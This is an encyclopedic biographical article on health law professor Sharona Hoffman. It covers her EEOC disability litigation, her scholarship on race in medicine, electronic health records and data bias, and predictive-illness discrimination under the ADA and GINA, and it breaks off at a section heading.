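# Sharona Hoffman, health law scholar at Case Western Reserve University

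## Education, law practice and career at Case Western Reserve

Sharona Hoffman is an American law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio, where she teaches health law, employment discrimination and civil procedure. Before she became an academic, she spent six years suing employers for the federal government. She has continued to draw on the law she used there as her subject changed from medical examinations at work to electronic health records, then to predictions of future illness and to medical AI. Her experience of having to prove discrimination in court is the main reason her work matters to the law of medical AI. When a hospital's software serves one racial group worse than another, somebody has to work out which existing statute covers the harm, what a patient would have to prove, and whether the patient can sue at all.

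Hoffman earned a degree in English literature from Wellesley College in 1985 and a law degree from Harvard in 1988, according to her curriculum vitae, published by Case Western Reserve University. She then clerked for a year for Douglas Hillman, chief judge of the federal district court for western Michigan. From 1989 to 1992 she was an associate at O'Melveny & Myers, a large Los Angeles firm. She spent much of her time there on litigation over the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, according to Emory University's *Sharona Hoffman, JD, LLM*. In 1992 the *Nebraska Law Review* published her first law review article, "Criminal Sanctions in Accidental Oil Spill Cases - Punishment without A Crime", which, judging by its title, opposed such sanctions.

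Big-firm work did not suit her, and from 1992 to 1998 she was a senior trial attorney in Houston for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. In Case Western Reserve University's *Sharona Hoffman, JD*, she says that several serious illnesses in her family during those years forced her to learn how American medicine and health insurance work. That led her to a master's degree in health law at the University of Houston, which she finished in 1999. "Everything was leading in the direction of health law," she said. She gave this account in 2026, when the university was honoring her, and such recollections tend to make a career look more direct than it was. But her court cases support it, since some of those she litigated in Houston already concerned doctors, medical tests and employers' use of the results.

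### The law she practised at the EEOC

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination against a person because of a protected trait such as race, sex or disability. An employer is not liable under this theory for harm it did not intend. Employers seldom admit to discriminating on purpose, so courts also accept indirect proof, following steps the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). In *EEOC v. Texas Bus Lines*, one of Hoffman's own cases, the magistrate judge went through these steps for a disability claim (Stacy 1996). The plaintiff first shows that she has a disability as the statute defines it, that she is qualified for the job, that the employer took some action against her, and that it replaced her with someone without a disability or treated such people better. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason, though it need not prove that this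 was the real reason. The plaintiff then has to show that the reason is a pretext, and she bears the burden of persuading the court throughout.

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral and that the employer cannot justify by necessity. The plaintiff need not prove intent. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which the Supreme Court decided under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees worked at the company's Dan River plant in Draper, North Carolina. Before the Act, Duke Power had confined Black workers to its Labor department, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In 1955 it began requiring a high school diploma for better jobs, and it later added minimum scores on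 aptitude tests. Both rules formally applied to everyone, but the company kept promoting white workers who had no diploma, and in 1966 all 81 employees in the four better-paid lines of work were white, according to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

The trial court found no intent to discriminate in either requirement and held that the statute did not cover the company's earlier segregation. The Supreme Court reversed by 8 votes to 0. Chief Justice Warren Burger framed the question as whether an employer may require a diploma or test score that has no significant relation to doing the job, and the Court held that it may not. As EBSCO describes the test, the plaintiffs first use statistics to show that a job requirement excludes one race far more than another, and the employer must then prove that the work requires it. Black residents of the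 state finished high school and passed the two tests at much lower rates than white residents, so Duke Power had to show that its jobs required a diploma or that level of score. It could not, and its managers' intent did not affect the result. Hoffman's later writing on algorithms returns to this theory because software has no motive for a plaintiff to prove.

The third body of law was new when Hoffman arrived. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) took effect for employers in 1992, so that, as she remembers it, every case was "cutting-edge and precedent-setting". Its Title I, on employment, protects a qualified individual, meaning a person who can perform the essential functions of the job with or without reasonable accommodation. Disability has three alternative definitions:

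- a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as walking, seeing or working;
- a record of such an impairment;
- being regarded by the employer as having one, even if the person is perfectly well.

The third definition of disability exists because other people's fears about illness can keep someone out of work just as the illness itself can. In the 1990s, a plaintiff had to show that the employer believed she was substantially limited. Congress relaxed that requirement in 2008, and an employer that acts on a perceived impairment can now be liable regardless of how limiting it believed the impairment to be. Hoffman's proposals on predicted illness build on this definition.

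The ADA also controls when an employer may ask about health. Before making a job offer, an employer may not examine applicants or ask whether they have a disability, though it may ask whether they can do particular tasks. Between the offer and the first day of work, it may require a medical examination and make the offer depend on the result, provided it examines everyone entering that kind of job. Once the person is at work, any examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer can therefore lawfully learn a great deal about a new hire's health after making the offer, but the ADA restricts how it uses that information.

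*Texas Bus Lines* concerned a medical examination given after a conditional job offer. In March 1994 Arazella Manuel applied to drive an eleven-passenger van between Houston's hotels and airports. She passed the road test, and the manager who interviewed her was impressed by her references and clean driving record and made her a conditional offer. Federal transport rules required a medical certificate. The doctor examined her for five or six minutes and marked her normal in every category on the form, but refused the certificate because he had decided that, at 345 pounds, she could not move quickly in an accident. He had not tested her agility, only watched her get up from a chair and walk down the hall. When asked how he knew what a bus driver's work involved, he said he had ridden buses. The company withdrew its offer.

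As the EEOC's counsel, Hoffman argued that Texas Bus Lines regarded Manuel as disabled, rather than that she had a disability, because courts at the time consistently refused to treat obesity as one. Stacy agreed that the company had regarded her as disabled. The transport rules set no weight limit, and the company's vice president knew the rules. The doctor testified that companies often hired drivers he had failed, or sent them to be examined elsewhere. The company could not escape liability by relying on an outside physician, because the ADA forbids an employer to do through a contract what it may not do directly. Its safety defense also failed, because that defense requires an assessment of the individual and a reasonable probability of substantial harm, and the company had offered only a theory about what might happen in a crash.

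The EEOC lost the other half of the case. Before making any offer, the company had asked applicants to list "physical defects" such as diabetes, back trouble and fits. Stacy held that these questions were lawful because they were relevant to driving a bus. That is a generous reading of the statute, which lets employers ask applicants what they can do but not what conditions they have. The whole ruling also comes from a single trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it.

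Hoffman's next traceable case about medical screening, *EEOC v. DSI Transport, Inc.*, was larger. According to Wilemon (2007), the EEOC's Houston office sued DSI, a trucking company, in May 1997 for refusing to hire drivers or revoking their offers because of back X-rays and other medical test results. According to the docket, Hoffman attended a scheduling conference that October, and the EEOC asked the court to substitute another lawyer for her in January 1998. The case settled eight months later, so the settlement was not her work alone. DSI agreed to pay the applicants a total of $200,000 and accepted court-approved rules on how it hired, what its examining physicians did, and which manager had to check the medical findings against the ADA.

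### Case Western Reserve and the Law-Medicine Center

Hoffman joined the Case Western Reserve law school as an assistant professor in 1999, the year she finished her master's degree. She became an associate professor in 2003 and a full professor in 2005, and served as an associate dean from 2006 to 2009. She has held the Edgar A. Hahn chair since 2012. Case Western Reserve University's *Sharona Hoffman, JD, LLM, SJD* lists this single post as both "Professor of Law" and "Professor of Jurisprudence". She also has a secondary appointment as professor of bioethics in the medical school. In 2017 she earned an S.J.D. in health law, the research doctorate of American law schools, from Case Western Reserve's law school.

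Hoffman joined the Law-Medicine Center as associate director in 2005 and has co-directed it with Maxwell Mehlman since 2006. A county coroner, a pathologist and a young law professor founded the center in 1953, and Mehlman and Hoffman describe it in *About Our Center* as the oldest health law program in the country. Cleveland's coroners had been elected officials without formal training, and the founders wanted lawyers and police to understand forensic evidence. In Case Western Reserve University's *Making health law history* (2023), Mehlman recalls that police cars used to line the streets around the law school because so many officers were taking the courses. When he became director in 1986, he changed the center's focus from the role of medicine in law to the role of law in medicine.

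Today the center trains law students and does some teaching for medical students. It runs courses and graduate degrees, brings in visiting scholars, and publishes a student-edited journal, *Health Matrix*, whose editors Hoffman advises. The law school's health law clinic gives free representation, and a third-year student may spend some 20 hours a week on a single case, such as a hearing on a client's Social Security benefits. Hoffman teaches students an approach close to her own. Because new technologies arrive before any legislation about them, she teaches students to ask early what the downsides are: "Is this going to disadvantage minorities or people who are not wealthy?"

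She has held several outside posts in public health. She spent sabbatical semesters at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2007 and 2014, and sat on the board of scientific counselors of its emergency preparedness office from 2008 to 2012. During the second sabbatical she worked on disease surveillance and electronic health records, the subject of her 2016 book. In 2013 she worked on the regulation of home care agencies at the Oregon Health Authority, on a fellowship from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars that drafts influential summaries of the law, elected her a member in 2017. In 2026 she became a Distinguished University Professor, the highest honor Case Western Reserve gives its faculty. She was one of three people to receive it that year, according to the university's *Three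 faculty members named Distinguished University Professors*.

Hoffman ranked 9th among the most-cited health law scholars in the United States for 2016–2020, and another citation ranking put her 25th in 2026. The first ranking is by Brian Leiter, a law professor who ranks legal scholars by field using citation counts that Gregory Sisk and colleagues collect from the Westlaw database. Hall and Cohen (2021), in *Most-Cited Health Law Scholars in Westlaw, 2016-2020*, reprinted Leiter's list with two scholars from outside law schools added, which moved Hoffman to a tie for 10th. She and four others on the extended list had 160 citations each; the leader, Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown, had 430. Hall and Cohen warn that the method ignores citations outside legal literature, a serious gap in a field that publishes in medical journals, and tends to miss the later names on co-written articles. The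 second problem probably has little effect on Hoffman's count, because she is the first author of most of her work with her most frequent collaborator, the computer scientist Andy Podgurski.

The 2026 figure comes from HeinOnline, a rival database with its own formula. It scores each author on five measures: recent citations, older citations, two indexes of how many of the author's papers have been cited repeatedly, and the number of times users opened the author's articles in the past twelve months. HeinOnline converts each measure x to a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the average for the subject and σ is the standard deviation, then averages the five z-scores with equal weight. It counts only articles it files under health subjects, so any of Hoffman's articles filed solely under employment or technology are excluded. Because the two rankings use different methods, 9th place on Leiter's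 scale and 25th on HeinOnline's don't show whether Hoffman's standing rose or fell.

A fairer comparison is with Leiter's own later list, *10 most-cited Health Law faculty in the U.S., 2019-2023 (CORRECTED)* (Leiter Reports, 2024), which does not include Hoffman. Tenth place on that list required 220 citations, whereas 160 had earlier been enough for ninth, and the underlying database had grown somewhat in between. Her own citation count may well have risen even though she left the published top ten.

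### *Aging with a Plan* and the work on cognitive decline

Hoffman's first book, *Aging with a Plan* (2015), is for the general public. In the 18 months from May 2013, both her parents and her mother-in-law died and her husband learned that he had Parkinson's disease, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law professor Sharona Hoffman’s new book offers wide-ranging tips on aging*. She already taught the law on many of the decisions the family faced, but she learned things from the experience that legal doctrine had not taught her.

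In *Aging with a Plan*, Hoffman argues that people make bad decisions in a crisis they know nothing about, so they should prepare in middle age, both for their parents and for themselves. She calls this "aging preparedness". She described the book's contents in an interview for the law professors' blog The Faculty Lounge, *“Aging with a Plan” (Sharona Hoffman)* (2015). The book begins with what retirement costs, how to save for it, and what to know before buying long-term care insurance or taking a reverse mortgage. The legal chapter covers wills, which more than 40% of baby boomers had not made, and the documents readers need to name someone to make their financial and medical decisions if dementia or an injury leaves them unable to. Other chapters discuss when an older person should stop driving, how to choose between nursing homes, assisted living and care at home, and how to coordinate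 several specialists. Hoffman also asks readers to decide in advance whether they would want everything done to prolong their lives. Each chapter ends with a checklist.

Hoffman's least conventional advice is about where to live. She doubts that "aging in place", the usual recommendation to stay in one's own home for as long as possible, is best for everyone. She told Wellesley Magazine's *On Aging Well* that isolation and a loss of purpose damage health, and that a retirement community can provide company and things to do. For people without children or other family nearby, the book describes professionals who will manage bills, medical care and the house. Because of the cost, much of the plan suits households with savings better than those without. Hoffman herself recommends geriatric care managers and home aides to readers who "have the money".

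The book has received few independent reviews. *Wellesley Magazine* reviewed it warmly and praised how Hoffman weaves her own experience into the advice, but it is the alumnae magazine of her old college. The university quotes endorsements written for the publisher by a former president of AARP and others. The second edition, listed at 220 pages in Anthem Press' *Aging with a Plan* (2022), appeared in January 2022. Hoffman has since presented it at public libraries, synagogues and retirement communities.

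The same year, she began to publish on how institutions should respond to cognitive decline, a legal problem as well as the family matter discussed in the book. "Cognitive Decline and the Workplace" appeared in the *Wake Forest Law Review* in 2022. The ADA rules she had litigated in the 1990s put employers in a difficult position. A manager who worries about a forgetful employee may not simply order a test, because a medical examination of a current employee must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the manager instead acts on a hunch about the employee's age or memory, the employee may have a claim that the firm regarded her as disabled, much as Texas Bus Lines regarded Arazella Manuel. But doing nothing may put customers or colleagues at risk.

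Cognitive decline in physicians puts patients at risk, and the state board that licenses the physicians is often the body that has to act. Hoffman discussed this problem in "Physicians and Cognitive Decline: A Challenge for State Medical Boards", published in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, also in 2022. She spent that spring as a visiting scholar in the bioethics department of the National Institutes of Health, where, Case Western Reserve University reported at the time, she was working on cognitive decline among health care providers. The Law-Medicine Center held its annual conference on cognitive decline in March 2024, and a further chapter on physicians is due in 2027.

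Drivers are the hardest group to reach because most have no employer or professional board monitoring their driving. Hoffman and her colleague Cassandra Robertson called for both medical and regulatory oversight of drivers in a short piece for *Health Affairs Forefront* in January 2024, and wrote about the subject at length in the *UC Irvine Law Review* in 2025. Tom Simmons, a law professor, reviewed the longer article favorably on Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend work they like.

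## From workplace discrimination to electronic health records, 1996–2016

### What an employer may learn about a worker's health

Hoffman first wrote about doctors' role in hiring while she was still suing employers over it. In *First, Do No Harm* (1996), she argued that an employer who rejects an applicant on a doctor's advice remains liable under the ADA. The court in *Texas Bus Lines* reached the same result that year. A doctor can report medical findings, but the employer has to decide whether they prevent the applicant from doing the job.

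That still left employers free to collect the information. Hoffman's *Preplacement Examinations and Job-Relatedness* (2001) covers the period between a job offer and the first day of work, when the ADA lets an employer examine a new hire for almost anything. She reported that almost 70% of major American firms required medical tests at this stage, some of which had little to do with work. Employers looked for breast and colon cancer, HIV, sickle cell anemia, pregnancy and Huntington disease. More than 15% asked for family medical histories, nearly 40% used psychological tests, and a few already used genetic tests.

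Hoffman proposed that Congress amend the ADA to forbid any preplacement examination that is not job-related. A bus company could still test a new driver's eyesight, but it could not screen the driver for colon cancer. She argued that people lose privacy in unrelated examinations and may learn of a serious illness from a stranger, without counseling. In her view, employers also suffer because they pay for needless tests, invite lawsuits and damage morale.

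Her most persuasive reason for limiting what employers collect is that they may be tempted to use the results to discriminate. The ADA already forbids them to misuse what they learn, but a person who loses a job after the company has read their file must prove why they lost it. Limiting collection avoids that problem. Employers can respond that a full examination gives them a baseline for judging later injury claims. Her survey figures measure how much testing took place but not how many people lost work because of it.

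Congress has not adopted the amendment, but in 2008 it closed part of the gap with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which bars employers from requesting genetic information, including a worker's family medical history. Most of the other tests on Hoffman's list remain lawful after a job offer.

Hoffman also wrote about medicine outside the workplace. Case Western Reserve University's list of her publications from 1999 to 2005 includes articles on insurance coverage for experimental treatments, placebos in drug trials, and prisoners as research subjects. The dates fit her own account of how she came to health law.

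### The case against "race" in law and medicine

In *Is There A Place for Race As a Legal Concept* (2004), Hoffman argued that lawmakers and judges should stop using the word "race". She wrote that genetics, medicine and the social sciences offer no reliable definition of it, and that the word suggests humanity is divided into subspecies, some better than others. Because law shapes what people believe, she argued, it should not give that idea authority. She added that the word makes political arguments unclear, since a speaker who mentions racial inequality may mean skin color, social class or continent of origin. She proposed that future statutes and judgments use narrower terms, such as "color", "national origin", "continent of origin" and "descent from ancestors of a particular color, national origin, or religion".

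Hoffman presented the idea to colleagues at a lunch in April 2005. In the invitation, which appears in Case Western Reserve University's *Race and the Law* (2005), the host raised two difficulties. The Fifteenth Amendment uses the word "race", and changing the word throughout the statutes might make little difference. A further problem is that discrimination does not depend on sound biology. Duke Power confined workers to its Labor department because it classed them as Black, and a law against that practice has to cover the classification the company used. Hoffman's phrase about ancestors of a particular color would probably cover it, but a critic could fairly object that the phrase means the same thing as "race".

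Her medical version of the argument is stronger, because a doctor who relies on a poor category can harm the patient directly. In June 2005 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved BiDil, a heart failure drug, for "self-identified black patients" only. BiDil combines two older drugs that widen blood vessels. Researchers had tested the combination on heart patients from 1980 to 1985 and found that it reduced deaths, though with only borderline statistical significance. The later trial behind the approval enrolled only patients who identified as Black, so it could show that the drug helped them but not that it helped them more than it would have helped others.

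In *"Racially-Tailored" Medicine Unraveled* (2005), Hoffman described how treating patients according to race can go wrong. A doctor may misjudge a patient's ancestry from her appearance, and nearly seven million Americans had reported more than one race in the 2000 census. He may also forget that a disease he associates with one group occurs in others, as sickle cell disease does in people of Mediterranean and Indian descent. Hoffman also warned that employers might come to see some groups as sicker than others, clinics might give minorities different and worse care, and Black patients might trust doctors even less. She thought the practice might also violate federal and state anti-discrimination law.

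Her alternative was "attribute-based" medicine. Researchers would look for factors that affect how patients respond to a drug, such as a genetic variant, diet, smoking, stress or exposure to toxins, and doctors would test for these or ask about them. She wanted the boards that approve medical research to hold investigators to this standard, and she asked journalists to report supposed racial differences carefully. She called targeting by race "a misguided approach" at a conference, as MDedge reported in *Targeted Medicine Should Look to Attributes, Not Race*.

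The proposal's practical weakness in 2005 was that it needed cheap, wide-ranging genetic screening, which Hoffman herself expected only in the future. A doctor treating a heart failure patient had to decide without it. She later relaxed her rule about the word "race," which she put in quotation marks throughout in 2005. *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care* (Hoffman and Podgurski 2020) uses the word without them, and a lawyer must identify patients by race to show that software treats Black patients worse.

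### Immutability and the dreadlocks case

The arrival of GINA, together with the 2008 amendments that widened the ADA, led Hoffman to ask what the protected traits have in common. Federal employment law by then covered race, color, national origin, sex, pregnancy, religion, age, disability, genetic information and citizenship status. In *The Importance of Immutability in Employment Discrimination Law* (2011), she considered two familiar explanations: that the law protects minorities with a history of mistreatment, and that it rules out traits irrelevant to doing a job. She found both flawed. A better one, she argued, is that all these traits are immutable, provided the word has two alternative meanings:

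- an accident of birth, such as ancestry or age;
- a trait that a person cannot change, or that is so fundamental to her identity that an employer should not require her to change it.

The second definition is needed to cover religion and pregnancy. People convert to new religions and plan pregnancies, so neither trait is immutable in the ordinary sense. Hoffman replied that conversion is unthinkable for a devout believer, and that employers should not be able to press people into decisions about either. The definition also applies to disabilities such as deafness. Some deaf people decline cochlear implants because they value deaf culture and sign language. The amended ADA still protects them, because courts now assess a disability without considering devices that might relieve it.

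Hoffman conceded that immutability does not explain why federal law leaves out some traits. The statutes did not cover sexual orientation, appearance, parental status, marital status or political affiliation, though some of these are as hard to change as religion. She concluded that the law lacked coherence, and hoped that attention to immutability would push Congress to protect more traits. The Supreme Court brought sexual orientation within Title VII in 2020, but it relied on its interpretation of the word "sex" rather than on immutability.

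In *Against Immutability* (2015), the law professor Jessica Clarke argued that the broader definition shares the faults of the older one, and tested it on borderline traits such as obesity, pregnancy and criminal records. Obesity is an awkward case for Hoffman, who had argued Arazella Manuel's side in *Texas Bus Lines*. Many people cannot lose weight permanently, but few would call their weight fundamental to who they are. Somebody has to judge which traits matter enough, and calling a trait "immutable" can hide that judgment.

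In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, a court used the narrower meaning to limit protection. In May 2010 Chastity Jones, a Black woman, applied to answer telephones at a claims-processing company in Mobile, Alabama. The company hired her, but its human resources manager then noticed her short dreadlocks and said that dreadlocks "tend to get messy" but that Jones's were not. Jones refused to cut them off, and the company withdrew the offer. The EEOC sued in 2013, and the trial court dismissed the case the next year without hearing evidence.

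The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed in September 2016 and issued a revised opinion in December, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*. It held that Title VII protects immutable traits, and that the EEOC had not alleged that dreadlocks are immutable. According to Justia's summary, *EEOC v. Catastrophe Mgmt. Solutions* (2016), the judges also gave little weight to the EEOC's guidance because the agency had taken the opposite position in an earlier case and had not explained the change.

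Both versions of the opinion cite Hoffman's article, according to her curriculum vitae. A citation is weak evidence of influence, and the court was already bound by a 1975 precedent, *Willingham v. Macon Telegraph*, which Hoffman had listed among the cases that treat immutability as central to Title VII. The result also ran against her purpose. When the full Eleventh Circuit declined to rehear *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* in 2017, Judge Adalberto Jordan explained that by an immutable trait the panel had meant one present from birth that a person cannot permanently change. That is close to Hoffman's first definition. Her second would at least have let Jones argue that the hairstyle was part of her identity.

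Three judges dissented. Judge Beverly Martin wrote that the Supreme Court had abandoned the immutability test in 1989, when it allowed a woman to sue over complaints that she was not feminine enough. Martin added that the EEOC had in any case alleged that dreadlocks form naturally in Black hair. Jordan replied that a claim based on how many more Black people wear dreadlocks is a disparate impact claim, which the EEOC had declined to bring. In 2018, the Supreme Court turned away Jones's attempt to appeal.

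### The collaboration with Andy Podgurski

Hoffman wrote about software with a different collaborator, her husband Andy Podgurski, a computer scientist at Case Western Reserve. She thanked him for comments on the BiDil article in 2005, and their first joint article appeared in 2007. By 2013 they had published ten together. Her stated reasons for entering health law explain why she wrote about medicine but not computers. The acknowledgments and dates suggest that Podgurski's expertise led her to write about computers, though this is an inference, not her own account.

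Hoffman and Podgurski's work on electronic health records (EHRs) was timely. In 2004 President George W. Bush had set a goal that most Americans would have EHRs within ten years, and in 2009 Congress approved billions of dollars to pay doctors and hospitals to adopt them. While legal discussion of the new systems centered on privacy, Hoffman and Podgurski repeatedly asked whether the software worked and whether the information in it was accurate.

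Hoffman and Podgurski first examined the security of electronic health information. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health information law, limits who may use or receive a patient's information. The Security Rule requires the organizations it covers to keep electronic patient information confidential, prevent improper changes to it and make it available when a doctor needs it. Their 2007 paper, "In Sickness, Health, and Cyberspace," argued that the Security Rule covered too few organizations. It applied to insurers, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their claims, but not to the many other businesses that hold health data. They also found its standards vague and objected that patients could not sue under HIPAA if their data leaked. They proposed wider coverage, more specific standards and a right to sue.

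In 2009, Congress made some of the changes they wanted. It applied the Security Rule directly to the contractors of hospitals and insurers, required notice to patients after a breach, and let state attorneys general sue. Patients still cannot sue under HIPAA.

In "Finding a Cure" (2008), Hoffman and Podgurski turned from stolen data to dangerous software. An EHR system transmits drug orders, warns of allergies and reminds doctors about tests, so a design fault can injure a patient, as a faulty infusion pump can. But vendors could sell these systems without the kind of safety review that the FDA gives many medical devices. Hoffman and Podgurski called for federal regulation of the systems' quality, continued monitoring after hospitals began using them, and the ability to exchange records between systems. The 2009 subsidies brought in a certification program. Hoffman and Podgurski responded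 in 2011 with an article whose title ends "What about Safety?", because a product can have every required function and still confuse its users.

The next article, "E-Health Hazards" (2009), examined who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a nurse weighs a child at 44 pounds (20 kilograms) but types 44 into a field for kilograms. The doctor orders a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplies correctly and displays 660 milligrams, but the child should have 300. The doctor, who has twelve minutes for the visit and sees a precise figure on the screen, approves the dose.

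In a malpractice suit, the family must show that the doctor or hospital fell below the standard of reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The doctor can blame a badly designed EHR screen, but the system also records what she opened and when, and a lawyer can ask why she did not notice that a small child was listed as weighing 44 kilograms. A complete record also gives her far more to read, and a jury may expect her to have read it all. Hoffman and Podgurski recommended federal safety rules for the systems and authoritative clinical guidelines on how doctors should use them. Guidelines would help careful doctors defend themselves, but detailed ones would also give plaintiffs more steps that they could accuse a doctor of skipping.

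### From a faulty record to a false finding

In 2011 Hoffman and Podgurski proposed that doctors use health records to compare how different treatments had worked for patients like the one they were treating (Case Western Reserve University, *Professors Hoffman, Podgurski publish article on electronic health records*). They were more cautious in "The Use and Misuse of Biomedical Data: Is Bigger Really Better?" (2013). They warned that records are often wrong or incomplete, that bias in the data or in a researcher's assumptions can lead to false conclusions about causes, and that people with a political or commercial agenda can search a large database until they find the result they want.

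A simple calculation shows why a bigger database may not help. Imagine that 1,000 patients take drug A and 1,000 take drug B, and that 10% of each group has a stroke. The drugs are equally safe. Patients on drug A mostly return to the hospital whose records the researchers are using, so its EHR captures 90% of their strokes. Patients on drug B often go elsewhere, and the EHR captures only 60%. The researchers therefore count 90 strokes among the first group and 60 among the second. The relative risk they observe is

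RR observed = RR true × (share recorded for A ÷ share recorded for B) = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5

Drug A appears to raise the risk of stroke by half, a risk ratio of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects only uncertainty due to chance, runs from about 1.1 to 2.1, so the finding looks statistically significant. With 100,000 patients in each group, the estimate is still 1.5 and just as wrong, but it looks far more certain because the interval narrows to between 1.45 and 1.55.

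Hoffman and Podgurski recommended better data, sounder methods for inferring causes, and training for those who rely on the results, including lawyers and policymakers. These remedies take time, and an audit of one hospital's records cannot find a stroke that another hospital treated. Their 2020 article applies the same concern to algorithms trained on health records.

### Where employment law and health records met

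Hoffman combined her work on workplace discrimination and electronic health records in "Employing E-Health" (2010), a symposium article she wrote alone. In 2001 she had worried about what an employer could learn from a medical examination. An employer could learn much more from an electronic record, at little cost. After making a job offer, an employer may ask a new hire to authorize the release of medical records and may withdraw the offer if the new hire refuses. Someone had to find, copy and read paper files, but a digital file covering decades of care can arrive in seconds, and a computer can search it.

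Hoffman warned that employers or their consultants might build scoring algorithms to identify workers likely to be costly or often ill. HIPAA offers limited help because it does not govern the employer's copy of a health record once the patient has authorized its release, although the ADA requires the employer to keep that copy confidential. GINA restricts requests for the family histories that many records contain. Hoffman's 2010 warning about scoring applicants was a prediction rather than a report of what employers were doing. It anticipated her later proposal to amend the ADA to cover predictions of future illness.

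### *Electronic Health Records and Medical Big Data* (2016)

Cambridge University Press published Hoffman's *Electronic Health Records and Medical Big Data: Law and Policy* in 2016, and a Chinese translation followed. The book develops a decade of her articles into one argument. The first part covers the benefits and faults of EHR systems, government regulation, security, and liability for errors. The second covers medical big data, meaning health-related data of high volume, variety and velocity, drawn from records, insurance claims, devices and other sources. Hoffman discusses patients' privacy and consent, the quality and analysis of the data, and the growing practice of making health data public.

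Hoffman's main claim is that privacy is only part of the problem with electronic health records. Errors in a secure record can still harm the patient, and researchers can publish false results even after removing every name from a database. She therefore recommends changes to technology and research practice as well as to the law. She wants research on medical data to continue under better safeguards.

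Later rules addressed her concerns unevenly, going furthest on the exchange of records. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, prohibits vendors and providers from unreasonably blocking the sharing of health information. A 2020 rule under the act also bars vendors of certified systems from using contracts to stop doctors from reporting safety problems. But the act moved away from the safety review that Hoffman and Podgurski had sought in 2008 by excluding much record-keeping software from the FDA's definition of a medical device.

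Easier exchange of health records then created a new privacy problem. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and a record that a clinic in one state shares for good medical reasons can now reach a state that treats the care as a crime. That November in *JAMA*, Hoffman, Daniel Walker and Julia Adler-Milstein looked for ways to protect reproductive health information without giving up progress on exchange. Later that month Hoffman published an overview of health privacy and security law in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s series on the fundamentals of health law, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Professor Sharona Hoffman publishes in JAMA and New England Journal of Medicine* (2022). In 2024 the federal government amended the HIPAA Privacy Rule to restrict the disclosure of records for investigations into lawful reproductive care, but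 a federal court in Texas struck down most of the amendment in June 2025.

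## Discrimination based on predicted illness, 2017–2019

In 2010 Hoffman had warned that employers might score applicants from their health records, and by 2017 she thought they could do it without the records. *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (*Hastings Law Journal*, 2017) is about predictive health data, which is information used to infer that a healthy person may become ill or disabled later. This information can come from shopping habits and social media posts as well as from medical files. Hoffman found that under employment discrimination law, an employer could often reject a healthy person because of a predicted illness or disability without breaking any statute.

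### The gap between the ADA and GINA

If an accounting firm makes a woman a conditional job offer and then worries that heart disease will make her expensive to insure, her rights depend on where that worry came from.

If a medical examination shows that an accountant with a job offer already has heart disease, the ADA protects her. The firm can withdraw the offer only if the disease keeps her from doing the job or makes her a danger in it, which would be hard to show for an accountant.

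If she is healthy but the firm learns that a genetic test found a mutation linked to heart disease, GINA forbids the firm to reject her because of it. The statute defines genetic information as her genetic tests, her relatives' genetic tests and her relatives' illnesses, so the firm may not act on her father's heart attack either. GINA also restricts requests for such information, so the firm can break the law by asking for it.

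Finally, suppose she is healthy and the firm knows nothing about her genes or family. A data company has rated her a high risk because her supermarket loyalty card shows that she buys little healthy food and she posts online about sleeping badly. The ADA doesn't cover her, because she has no impairment or record of one, and the firm doesn't think she has one now. GINA doesn't cover her either, because the rating uses no genetic information. She may have no claim, although the firm feared the same disease in all three cases. She would be better off if the firm had mistakenly concluded that she was already ill, since the ADA protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as impaired.

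Several federal appeals courts have read the ADA as Hoffman did, in cases that the health law scholar Mark Rothstein cites in *Predictive Health Information and Employment Discrimination under the ADA and GINA* (2020). In *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railroad* (2019), a railroad refused to hire a severely obese man to operate heavy equipment because he might develop a condition that suddenly incapacitated him. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the railroad because fearing that someone will develop an impairment is not the same as regarding him as having one. Arazella Manuel had won in 1996 because the court found that the bus company already regarded her as disabled. Rothstein doubts that medical evidence supported the railroad's fear, but the ruling meant that the railroad did not have to produce any.

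### How employers can get the data

In a related book chapter, Hoffman describes where an employer could find predictive data. Social media is the easiest source. In a 2016 survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers, 60% said they looked at candidates' pages. Another source is wellness programs, which encourage workers to exercise or lose weight. The vendors that run them routinely ask workers about their health and may pass some of the answers to the employer. In 2016, 83% of firms that had 200 or more workers and offered health benefits had such a program.

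Data brokers gather and sell personal information from shops, public records and websites, and have sold lists of people with depression, dementia and AIDS. Most of this trade falls outside HIPAA. Walmart reportedly hired a company called Castlight to identify workers who had back problems or were likely to become pregnant, so it could advise them about health care. Hoffman pointed out that an employer could use the same list to discriminate.

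Some of the clues have no obvious connection with medicine. Hoffman cites reports that bicycle shop customers and midterm voters tend to be healthier than others, and that people with low credit scores tend to be less healthy. She explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Data* (2018) that the ADA also lets employers gather clues at the medical examination after a job offer, where they could have a new hire's retinas photographed or speech analyzed. Google had used retinal photographs to predict heart disease, and IBM had used speech to predict psychosis.

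Most of this evidence concerns what employers could do. Hoffman reports that some employers already rejected applicants who smoked or were obese because they expected health problems, but she gives no count of healthy people who lost work because of a purchased score. In the *Shell* case, a railroad openly rejected a man over a predicted illness, though it needed only his height and weight to do so.

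### The two amendments

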